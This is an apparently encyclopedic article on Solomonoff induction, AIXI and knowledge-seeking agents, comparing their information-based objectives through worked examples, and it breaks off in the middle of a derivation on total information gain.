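# Knowledge-seeking objectives for machines based on Solomonoff induction

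## Solomonoff prediction and the agents built on it

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how any sequence of data will continue. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and revises the weights as data arrive. No computer can carry it out exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal for judging methods that can run. Starting in 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, chooses actions in an unknown world to collect as much reward as it can.

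Knowledge-seeking agents are a later development of the same theory. They use Solomonoff's method to form beliefs and Hutter's to plan, but their objective is some measure of what they learn, whereas AIXI's is an external reward. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which lead to different behaviour.

### Hypotheses as programs

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out Solomonoff's construction as follows. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and let it read bits from an input tape and write symbols to an output tape without ever going back on either. Then feed it fair coin flips. A particular program p, which is |p| bits long, turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so a ten-bit program has about one chance in a thousand and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior M assigns to a string x the probability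 that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit it needs to read to print x. Otherwise it would also count every longer program that begins with the same bits. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

In this formula, short programs contribute most, which reflects Ockham's preference for simple explanations, and every program that fits the data contributes something, which reflects Epicurus' advice to keep all explanations that agree with the evidence. Some programs print a few symbols and then stop or run forever without printing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure, and Solomonoff proposed rescaling the forecasts at each step so that they add up to one.

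A second way of writing the same thing is more convenient once actions enter. Instead of programs that print strings, take hypotheses ν that each assign probabilities to strings, and give each one the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. The average of their forecasts is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Leike credits Wood and colleagues with proving that M is a mixture of this kind. The program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, called the reference machine, but changing the machine alters them by at most a constant.

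Bayes' rule updates the weights. After the data x, the weight of ν is w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x)/ξ(x), so a hypothesis gains weight when it assigned the data a higher probability than the mixture ξ did. For example, take four hypotheses about a string of 0s and 1s, with programs 2, 3, 3 and 5 bits long. Their raw weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum gives the starting weights below.

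| Hypothesis | Program length | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 111 | After 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0 |
| Alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 bits | 0.235 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.200 |
| Three 1s, then 0s for ever | 5 bits | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| Mixture's forecast that 1 comes next | | 0.882 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.868 | 0.100 |

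The second 1 eliminates the alternating hypothesis. The fair-coin hypothesis is never eliminated, because it allows every string, but each symbol halves its weight relative to any hypothesis that predicted that symbol with certainty. The five-bit hypothesis starts with very little weight, but a single 0 in the fourth place raises it to 80 per cent. The full theory uses the same arithmetic on a table with infinitely many rows.

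### Entropy, divergence and the convergence theorem

How well does such a mixture predict? The answer needs two quantities from information theory, and the rival definitions of knowledge need them too. The first is entropy, the average surprise that a forecast P leads one to expect, where the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability:

Ent(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails has a surprise of 3.32 bits, so the coin's entropy, which is the average surprise, is 0.47 bits.

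The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast Q lies from a distribution P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a forecaster assumes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss, which is the forecaster's average extra surprise from using the wrong distribution. If the coin is fair and the forecaster expects 90 per cent heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Since swapping the two distributions changes the value, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the true distribution P and the forecast Q agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. When everyone knows that a coin is fair, its entropy is one bit per toss because each toss is unpredictable, but the divergence is zero because nobody has anything left to learn about the coin.

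The central property of the universal mixture is dominance. Since ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(P) · P(x) for every string x and every hypothesis P in the mixture

In the toy case, the five-bit hypothesis has a starting weight of 0.059 and gives the string 1110 probability 1. The mixture gives that string probability 0.074, which is above 0.059, as dominance requires. If w(P) = 2^(−K(P)), taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that the mixture's total surprise on any data exceeds that of P by at most K(P) bits. If P is true, the expected excess equals the divergence KL(P, ξ) summed over all time steps, so this sum is at most K(P) bits even over an infinite future.

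Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and the predictor always names the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. Each time it is wrong, it had given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the true string falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−|p|), where p is a program that prints the sequence. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes in total on a sequence with a 100-bit program.

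For sequences with genuine chance in them, mistakes are unavoidable even for somebody who knows the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the result in its usual short form: if the informed predictor expects to make E errors, Solomonoff's expects about E + O(√E). Leike gives the constants. For a true distribution P that a computer can calculate, the expected excess is at most

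K(P) · ln 4 + √(2 · E · K(P) · ln 16)

With K(P) = 100 bits and E = 10,000 unavoidable errors, the bound allows about 2,500 extra errors, or 25 per cent of E. When E reaches a million, it allows about 23,700, or 2.4 per cent. The allowed excess grows with E but becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

Leike shows that if the data come from a computable distribution, the probabilities M assigns converge to the true ones, both for the next symbol and for any hypothesis about the whole infinite sequence, such as "no further 0 will ever appear". He also points out that on a deterministic sequence, the probability M gives to the true next symbol approaches 1, but the difference from 1 shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0. M still makes few wrong predictions on such a sequence.

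All this assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. Leike defends this assumption for the class of all computable hypotheses on the grounds that current theories of physics are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy holds only a finite amount of information.

### Actions, value and AIXI

Unlike a predictor, an agent influences the sequence it observes. In Hutter's framework, at each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions would be motor commands and the observations camera images. The history hₜ is the record of all actions and percepts before step t. A policy π picks the next action based on the history. An environment ν gives the probability of the next percept given the history and the latest action, and μ denotes the real environment.

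This setting assumes less than textbook reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Textbook treatments usually assume that the latest percept contains everything relevant to what comes next, and often that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Here, environments may depend on the distant past and may contain traps, situations that the agent can never leave. The theory still makes one strong assumption, that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike accepts this for a program that plays chess, but notes that it often fails for real machines, which are part of the world and are computed by it.

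The universal mixture carries over from prediction to agents almost unchanged. Each environment ν assigns a probability to a sequence of percepts given a sequence of actions, and ξ averages these probabilities with the weights 2^(−K(ν)). *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a set of small programs that run such agents in a web browser, includes a demonstration of the updating. An agent in a maze knows that one tile holds a reward dispenser, but not which one. As it explores, it lowers the probability that the dispenser is on a tile it has visited and raises the probability for the tiles it has not.

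To choose between policies the agent needs a single number for each, and that number is the policy's value, its expected future reward. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the theory multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γₖ, chosen so that all the discounts add up to something finite. Write Γₜ for the sum of the discounts from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history hₜ is

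V(π, ν, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …)

and it always lies between 0 and 1. The discounts also settle how far ahead the agent looks. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total discount remains. With γₖ = 0.99^k and ε = 0.01 it is 459 steps, at every age of the agent. With γₖ = 1/k² it is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so an old agent plans further ahead than a young one. A simpler option, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adopts for his first definitions, is a fixed lifetime m after which nothing counts. Nothing in the theory picks out one of these as correct. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, remark, the balance between near and distant reward has no unique solution for tasks without an end, and somebody must choose it.

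If μ were known, the best policy would be the one with the highest value in μ. Hutter's idea is to put ξ where the unknown μ should stand. AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ, hₜ), and this quantity is an average over worlds, with the current weights:

V(π, ξ, hₜ) = Σ w(ν | hₜ) · V(π, ν, hₜ)

AIXI finds the maximum by, in effect, searching the tree of possible futures up to its horizon. It takes the best branch wherever it chooses an action and the average under ξ wherever it receives a percept. AIXI is therefore optimal on average. According to Genewein and colleagues, other agents may collect more reward in an individual environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

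In a small example, a machine has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.5 at every press. The right one gives 1 at every press in world A and 0 at every press in world B, and the agent gives world A a weight of 0.3. An agent that looks two steps ahead, without discounting, expects 1.0 from pressing left twice. If it tries the right button first and then keeps to whichever button is better, it expects 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it presses left. If it looks three steps ahead, it expects 1.5 from pressing left every time and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.6 from trying the right button first, so it presses right. The agent values finding out which world it is in only for the reward this brings. It explores when the expected gain from the discovery at least offsets the expected loss from exploring, which depends on the horizon and the prior.

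Since ξ depends on a prior, researchers have looked for a standard of success that refers only to the real environment. The one in most use here is asymptotic optimality. Let Vmax(μ, hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could achieve in μ from history hₜ onwards. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall vanishes, with probability one, whichever member of the class is the real μ:

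Vmax(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall vanishes:

(1/t) · Σ [Vmax(μ, hₖ) − V(π, μ, hₖ)] → 0 as t → ∞, summed over k = 1 to t

The weak version allows lapses to continue forever, as long as they become rare. Suppose a policy has a shortfall of 0.5 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero at every other step. After t steps it has had about √t lapses, so its average shortfall is about 0.5/√t, which goes to zero even though the shortfall itself keeps returning to 0.5. Both versions measure shortfall against the best continuation from the agent's actual history, so an agent that walks into a trap on its first step and then acts optimally within it has a shortfall of zero from then on.

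### What an acting agent does not learn

Solomonoff's predictor learns from whatever data it receives, and by the convergence theorem its predictions become accurate given enough data. AIXI has the same prior and update rule but learns only part of its environment. Leike proves that, for any policy the agent follows, the difference V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) goes to zero. The agent therefore learns to estimate correctly how well its own behaviour will do, but the guarantee does not cover behaviour it does not try.

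The two buttons show why. While the agent presses left, worlds A and B give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.3 and 0.7 however many times it presses. If the agent always looks just two steps ahead, it will press left forever. It correctly forecasts its own reward of 0.5 per step, but its forecast of 0.3 for the right button is wrong in both worlds. If world A is the real one, the agent misses half of the available reward at every step and never observes any evidence against its policy. AIXI has the same problem. Leike and Hutter note that it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior.

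AIXI also lacks a source for its rewards. In the formalism, the reward rₜ is part of the percept. Hutter's stated reason is that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. This is reasonable for a machine that is supposed to be useful to people, but AIXI has no aim until somebody has decided what reward it should receive in every situation it might bring about.

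In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed a different design for two reasons. He argued that an agent whose rewards must come from a "teacher" is not fully autonomous, and he cited the recent finding that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour. He described his alternative, the knowledge-seeking agent, as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It acts, as AIXI does, but like Solomonoff's predictor it needs nobody to set it a task. Its goal is to explore its world completely and optimally, and Orseau offered a proof that, for certain choices of horizon, it is strongly asymptotically optimal in pursuing that goal. Formally, the change is small. The agent keeps AIXI's cycle of actions and percepts and its planning under a universal prior, but replaces the reward with a number it computes from its own forecasts.

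## Seeking observations the agent cannot predict

Orseau's first measure of knowledge is based on ruling out possible worlds. Suppose that every world the agent considers possible is deterministic, so that each sequence of actions produces exactly one sequence of percepts. Each new percept can then contradict some of these worlds, which the agent discards permanently. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau equate knowledge with this process, so the agent knows more when less prior weight remains on worlds that fit the history.

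In the 2014 journal version, Orseau further objects to the teacher on the grounds that a design which needs one is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Aslanides describes the general scheme as a "utility agent", in which a function u of the history replaces the reward. AIXI is the special case in which u equals the reward in the latest percept.

The change also removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation. A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between collecting reward in ways it already knows (exploitation) and looking for better ones (exploration). Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that for a knowledge-seeking agent "exploration is exploitation".

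An agent that aimed at correct predictions would behave in nearly the opposite way to a knowledge-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau describe such an agent, which scores 1 for each percept it predicts correctly and therefore does best where nothing new happens. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau gives the extreme case of an agent that could make its predictions perfect by jumping into a trap where all its observations are the same whatever it does. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to the jump, because percepts it can already predict eliminate no hypotheses.

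### The two utilities

Write ξ(h) for the probability that the universal mixture, with its starting weights, gives to the percepts in a history h when the agent takes the actions in h. Orseau proposed two utilities, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) states on the whole history:

Square-KSA: u(h) = −ξ(h)

Shannon-KSA: u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent. Both utilities rise as ξ(h) falls, so both agents look for histories to which their own mixture assigns low probability. Aslanides applies the same two functions to the latest percept alone, using the forecast ξ(e | h) that the agent held just before percept e arrived. For Shannon-KSA, adding up the surprise of each percept gives the same total as scoring the whole history once, because the probability of a history is the product of the successive forecasts, and the logarithm of a product is the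 sum of the logarithms. For Square-KSA the two versions can differ, as the example below shows.

When the agent chooses an action it does not know which percept will follow, so it averages the utility over its forecast. For a single step, with the history left out of the notation, the averages are

expected Square utility = −Σ ξ(e)²

expected Shannon utility = −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e) = Ent(ξ)

The agents are named after these expressions, a sum of squares and Claude Shannon's entropy. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the forecast give the same percept. With N possible percepts, the scores range from −1 and 0, when one percept is certain, to −1/N and log₂ N, when all are equally likely. Because both agents prefer forecasts that are spread out, researchers call them entropy-seeking.

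### Why surprise measures learning in deterministic worlds

A deterministic world gives every percept a probability of either 1 or 0. The forecast ξ(e) is then the total current weight of the worlds that predicted e. When e arrives, Bayes' rule sets the weight of every other world to zero and multiplies the weight of each survivor by the same factor, 1/ξ(e). The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones:

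Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [w(ν | e)/w(ν)] = Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [1/ξ(e)] = −log₂ ξ(e)

The last step holds because the new weights add up to one. In a deterministic world, the surprise of a percept therefore equals the information it carries about which world is real. On average, then, the entropy of the next percept equals the information the agent expects to gain from it. Leike states the result for whole policies, where seeking entropy and seeking information about the environment have the same value function in classes of deterministic environments.

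Square-KSA can be interpreted similarly. A percept e occurs with probability ξ(e), and the worlds that remain possible after it have a combined weight of ξ(e). The expected remaining weight is therefore Σ ξ(e)², and Square-KSA picks the action that minimizes it.

Take four deterministic worlds, A, B, C and D, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The agent can run one of three tests.

| Test | Worlds it separates | Probabilities of the percepts | Shannon score (bits) | Square score |
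|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A from B, C and D | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A and B from C and D | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.811 | −0.625 |
| 3 | All four | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | −0.344 |

Both agents choose test 3, which identifies the real world at once, and both rank test 1 above test 2. Test 2 separates A and B from the other two worlds, but the agents already give A and B three quarters of the weight, so they expect to learn less from it.

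If test 3 is not available, the agent can run tests 1 and 2 one after the other. Together they separate A from B, and both from the pair C and D, for an expected total of 1.5 bits in either order. Scored on the whole history, Square-KSA also gets the same result in either order, −0.375. If it adds up a separate square score for each percept, it gets −1.25 with test 1 first and −1.29 with test 2 first, although it ends up with the same knowledge. Shannon's measure avoids this problem because logarithms turn products into sums.

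The two agents can also disagree about which test is better. Suppose one test has two equally likely results, and another has one result with probability 3/4 and eight with probability 1/32 each. Square-KSA prefers the first test, scoring it −0.5 and the second −0.57. Shannon-KSA prefers the second, scoring it 1.56 bits and the first 1 bit. Shannon-KSA values rare percepts highly, assigning about 10 bits to a one-in-a-thousand percept and about 20 to a one-in-a-million percept, while Square-KSA values the two almost equally. Shannon-KSA's utility therefore has no upper limit, although Aslanides defines utility agents as having bounded utility. This does little harm to planning when the set of percepts is finite, because the expected score of a single step cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of percepts.

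### The optimality theorem

According to Leike and Hutter, Orseau proved that the two agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Each agent's value, measured by its own utility, approaches the best achievable value.

An agent that knew its world completely would have nothing left to learn, so Ring and Orseau take the best achievable value to be that of a planner that knows the real environment μ but still computes the utility −ξ(h) from the learner's prior. The planner uses μ to foresee the results of actions and picks those that will in fact eliminate the most worlds for an agent with that prior. The learner has to guess which actions these are, but by the theorem its disadvantage vanishes.

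AIXI has no such guarantee with respect to reward. The results Aslanides collects include a proof that there is an environment in which AIXI's shortfall stays at one half from some time on. The two buttons described earlier show how the agents differ. An agent that looked two steps ahead for reward kept pressing the left button, which always gives 0.5, and never learned what the right one gives. Shannon-KSA scores the left button at zero, because it can predict the result, and the right button at 0.88 bits, using the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so it presses right on its first step. It then knows which world it is in and has no preference between the buttons, even if the right one gives twice as much reward.

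In a deterministic world, the agent can gain only a finite amount of knowledge. The real world μ gives the actual history probability 1, so by dominance ξ(h) never falls below w(μ), and the total surprise over the agent's life is at most −log₂ w(μ). If D is the real world in the example above, the agent can gain at most 3 bits. Under the universal prior, the limit is K(μ) bits.

A horizon function sets how much each future step counts, and Orseau's proof covers only one class of them. Ring and Orseau use an unusual one, which gives all the weight to the step exactly m steps ahead. Because −ξ(h) reflects every world eliminated since the start, its value at that one step accounts for everything the agent learns on the way. The informed planner has the same horizon as the learner. If m is five and the only informative test is ten steps away, neither has a reason to go there, so the shortfall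 is zero even though the agent stays ignorant. Optimality in this sense therefore does not by itself imply that the agent explores its whole world.

### Probabilities that do not add up to one

The equality between surprise and information assumes that the agent's forecast probabilities add up to one. The universal mixture is only a semimeasure, so its probabilities can add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter show with a small example that this gap can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. The example has two equally weighted worlds, two actions, α and β, and two percepts, 0 and 1. The agent looks one step ahead. In each world, an action produces the percept shown in the table with the stated probability. Otherwise, the world ends and the agent receives no percept.

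| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Mixture's forecast | Score without normalising | Score after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0, with probability 0.1 | 1, with probability 0.1 | 0.05 for 0, 0.05 for 1 | 0.432 | 1 |
| β | 0, with probability 0.5 | 0, with probability 0.5 | 0.5 for 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only α can reveal which world is real. Without normalising, α scores 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.432 and β scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the agent chooses β. It learns nothing, because the percept, if one comes, is 0 in both worlds. The score of β comes entirely from doubt about whether there will be a percept.

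The repair is Solomonoff's rescaling, known as normalisation:

ξnorm(e | h) = ξ(e | h) / Σ ξ(e′ | h), summed over all percepts e′

Normalising turns α's probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit, and β's probability of 0.5 into 1, which has an entropy of zero. The agent now chooses α. Normalising never lowers the probability of a history, so the mixture still dominates every hypothesis and is therefore still guaranteed to predict well.

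Square-KSA happens to choose α even without normalising, scoring it −0.005 against −0.25 for the alternative, but for a bad reason. All its scores are negative, so if an ended world adds nothing to the sum, the missing probability counts as the best possible result. An action that ended the world nine times in ten and otherwise always produced a 0 would score −0.01, well above a two-way test certain to produce an answer. Normalising removes this bias towards endings too, by ignoring them, and in Leike and Hutter's example the normalised agent chooses the action that ends the world with probability 0.9 over one that does so with probability 0.5.

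If the agent treated the end of the world as a third percept, its forecasts would add up to one. But β would then score 1 bit and α only 0.57, because in both worlds a coin toss decides after β whether anything more will happen. The agent would again choose β, which teaches it nothing.

### Noise that stays unpredictable

Chance causes the same trouble in worlds that never end, and there normalising cannot help. If world ν is real, the mixture's average surprise at the next percept is the entropy of ν itself plus the divergence KL(ν, ξ). Averaging over all worlds with their current weights gives

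Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ) + Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν)

The first sum is the expected information gain, as Aslanides derives from Bayes' rule. The second is the average noise within the worlds. In deterministic worlds the second sum is zero, so entropy equals expected information gain. In stochastic worlds, Shannon-KSA values a bit of noise as much as a bit of information.

Suppose the agent with the four worlds and three tests also has a screen which, in every world, shows one of four pictures at random. Watching the screen scores 2 bits, against 1.75 for test 3. Square-KSA also chooses the screen, which scores −0.25 against −0.344 for test 3. Since every world gives the pictures the same probabilities, watching leaves the weights of A, B, C and D unchanged, and the agent faces the same choice with the same scores at the next step. Planning further ahead does not change the choice, because watching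 for m steps is worth 2m bits, and replacing one of those steps with test 3 lowers the total by a quarter of a bit.

With a weaker source of noise, the agent stops exploring later. If the screen has only two pictures, worth 1 bit, the agent runs test 3 first and then watches the screen for ever because it has nothing left to learn. But if test 2, worth 0.811 bits, is the only test available, the agent never runs it. Aslanides points out that anyone could stop such an agent from exploring by providing a noise source with enough equally likely percepts to outweigh anything it could learn elsewhere. He calls the result getting "hooked on noise".

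Random pictures on a screen will surprise the agent just as much each time, even if it knows for certain that they are random and gives each one its correct probability. This surprise adds up without limit, so it eventually exceeds all the information the agent can expect to gain about the world. If the real world has a 100-bit program, the agent can expect to gain at most 100 bits of information about it over an infinite future, and a screen that provides 1 bit of surprise per step passes that total on step 101.

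Orseau acknowledged the fault to Muehlhauser. He said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He added that one could well call this "self-delusion".

Restricting the agent to deterministic worlds makes its score correct, but the agent can still value patternless data far more than a law of nature. Suppose a deterministic world contains a table of a million binary digits with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Each digit the agent reads eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so reading the table is worth about a million bits, while discovering a law of nature with a 100-bit program is worth about 100. Ring and Orseau accept this consequence in general terms when they write that, under the universal prior, the agent tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity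 of its knowledge, which is the length of the shortest description of that knowledge. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a newer agent he was developing with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter would probably not stay with one source for too long and so would not be a "monomaniac", though he qualified this with "it seems".

The newer agent keeps only the first of the two sums, the expected information gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) shows that this agent does not count noise as information.

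## Seeking evidence about which world is real

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure how much a scientist can expect to learn from an experiment. This measure, expected information gain, predates the agents that seek it. The scientist starts with a probability distribution over some unknown quantity, such as the share of patients that a drug cures. Each possible result of the experiment would turn this distribution into a new one. The measure is the entropy of the starting distribution minus the average entropy of the new ones, weighted by the probabilities that the scientist gives the results beforehand. Lindley applied it to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

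Lindley also compared some pairs of experiments without referring to any starting distribution. This is possible when one experiment is at least as informative as the other whatever the scientist believes. For example, two tosses of a coin are at least as informative as one. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes Lindley's measure as widely used in Bayesian statistics to develop prior distributions and models and to design experiments.

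KL-KSA, the agent that Orseau et al. designed, seeks the same quantity on a larger scale. The unknown is the whole environment, and every course of action counts as an experiment. The agent works with any countable set of hypotheses, but its designers focus on the set of all computable worlds, including those that involve chance, and base the starting weights on Solomonoff's prior.

### Information gain and the value of a policy

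With the history h written in, the information gain from a percept e is

IG(e | h) = Σ w(ν | he) · log₂ [w(ν | he)/w(ν | h)]

The same formula applies to a stretch of several steps, h′, in place of the single percept. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define the value of following a policy π for the next m steps as the gain that the agent expects from doing so:

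V_IG(π, h) = Σ ξ(h′ | h, π) · IG(h′ | h), summed over all stretches h′ of m steps

Here ξ(h′ | h, π) is the probability the mixture assigns to h′ if the agent follows π. KL-KSA follows a policy with the highest value.

Because the value covers every step in the planning horizon, the agent accepts steps that yield no information if they lead to something informative. Suppose it can either make an observation worth 0.5 bits, and another 0.2 bits if repeated, or spend one step walking to a laboratory where a test is worth 1 bit. If it plans one step ahead, it makes the observation. If it plans two steps ahead, it walks to the laboratory, because it expects 1 bit from the walk and the test and only 0.7 bits from observing twice.

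### From beliefs about worlds to forecasts of percepts

The definition compares two sets of beliefs about worlds, but the expected gain can also be written in terms of what the worlds predict. For a single step, with the history left out of the notation, the expected gain is

Σ ξ(e) · Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [w(ν | e)/w(ν)]

where the outer sum runs over percepts and the inner one over worlds. Bayes' rule gives w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e)/ξ(e), and this has two consequences. Dividing both sides by w(ν) shows that the ratio inside the logarithm equals ν(e)/ξ(e). Multiplying both sides by ξ(e) shows that the factor in front of the logarithm, ξ(e) · w(ν | e), equals w(ν) · ν(e). With both substitutions, and with the sum over worlds moved to the outside, the expected gain becomes

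Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(e) · log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)] = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ)

An action is therefore informative to the extent that the worlds the agent considers plausible assign different probabilities to its possible results. If they all assign the same probabilities, the mixture does too, so every divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, however unpredictable the percept is.

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the percept and the world. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses that form to compare KL-KSA with other agents that have no external reward. In its version, the agent has a single model with unknown parameters, so finding out which world is real means learning the parameters' values. Mutual information is symmetric, so a percept can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the world by as many bits as knowing the world would reduce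 uncertainty about the percept.

The derivation works in the same way for m steps, and Leike and Hutter define the agent's value function directly as a weighted sum of divergences. They replace the mixture ξ with its normalised form ξnorm but leave the individual worlds unnormalised, which distorts the scores when worlds can end. In their example with two actions, α and β, only α can reveal which world is real. With plain ξ, α scores 0.1 bits and β scores 0, which matches the information each provides. With ξnorm, they score −0.23 and −0.5. The agent still chooses α, but a third action that was certain to produce an uninformative percept would score 0 and beat it. The rescaling that Shannon-KSA needs can therefore make KL-KSA prefer an uninformative action to an informative one. This problem doesn't arise if no world can end and the weights add up to one, because ξ and ξnorm are then the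 same.

### Two coins

Suppose the agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers both equally likely.

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss but yields no information. Before the first toss of the biased coin, the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so this coin's entropy is also 1 bit. Somebody who knew the coin's bias would still face 0.469 bits of entropy, whichever bias it has. The remaining 0.531 bits are the expected information gain.

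If the first toss lands heads, the agent gives the 0.9 bias a weight of 0.9. It now forecasts heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Subtracting the same 0.469 bits of noise leaves 0.211 bits of information for the second toss. If the first toss lands tails, the figures are the same with heads and tails swapped. The following table extends this calculation to later tosses, averaging over the results of earlier ones.

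| Toss of the biased coin | Entropy of the forecast (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Uncertainty left about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

The gains add up to 1 bit in the long run, the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. If the possible biases were 0.6 and 0.4, the total would still be 1 bit, but the first toss would provide only 0.029 bits.

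Shannon-KSA scores both coins at 1 bit for the first toss, so it has no preference. If it chooses the biased coin, that coin's score falls to 0.680. The agent then switches to the fair coin and never returns. KL-KSA tosses the biased coin every time, since the fair one always scores zero. Orseau et al. report that the agent also behaved as they expected in various toy experiments.

An agent with the universal prior does not start out knowing that a coin is fair. Its hypotheses include worlds in which the coin is biased and worlds in which the tosses follow some hidden pattern. The first tosses of a fair coin therefore carry information, and KL-KSA may toss it for a while. As the alternatives lose weight, the remaining worlds assign each side a probability of one half. The expected information gain from further tosses then falls towards zero, and the agent loses interest in the coin as it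 learns that the tosses are noise.

### Results that make the agent less certain

Aslanides defines information gain differently, as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the percept minus their entropy after it, which is closer to how Lindley's measure works. The two definitions can disagree about a particular percept. Suppose the biased coin has landed heads once, so that the agent gives the two biases weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The second toss has these possible results:

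| Second toss | Probability | New weights | Divergence from old weights | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.374 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.737 | −0.531 |

Tails returns the agent to its original beliefs. By the entropy definition it has lost information, but by the divergence definition it has gained a good deal, because it has learned that its confidence was misplaced. Weighted by the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18, the values in each column average 0.211 bits. An agent chooses actions before it sees their results, so only the averages affect its choices, and both definitions lead to the same behaviour.

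The entropy and divergence definitions give different totals for what the agent has learned. After heads and then tails, the agent's beliefs are back where they started, and the falls in entropy add up to zero, but the divergences add up to 1.268 bits. The entropy definition also doesn't work when the beliefs have infinite entropy, because the difference between two infinite quantities is undefined.

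### The limit on total information

The expected gains from successive steps can be added, and their total has a limit. Consider one world ν and follow its weight along a history. At each step, take the logarithm of the new weight divided by the old one. When these logarithms are added up, each intermediate weight appears once above the line and once below it, so all of them cancel and only the last and the first remain:

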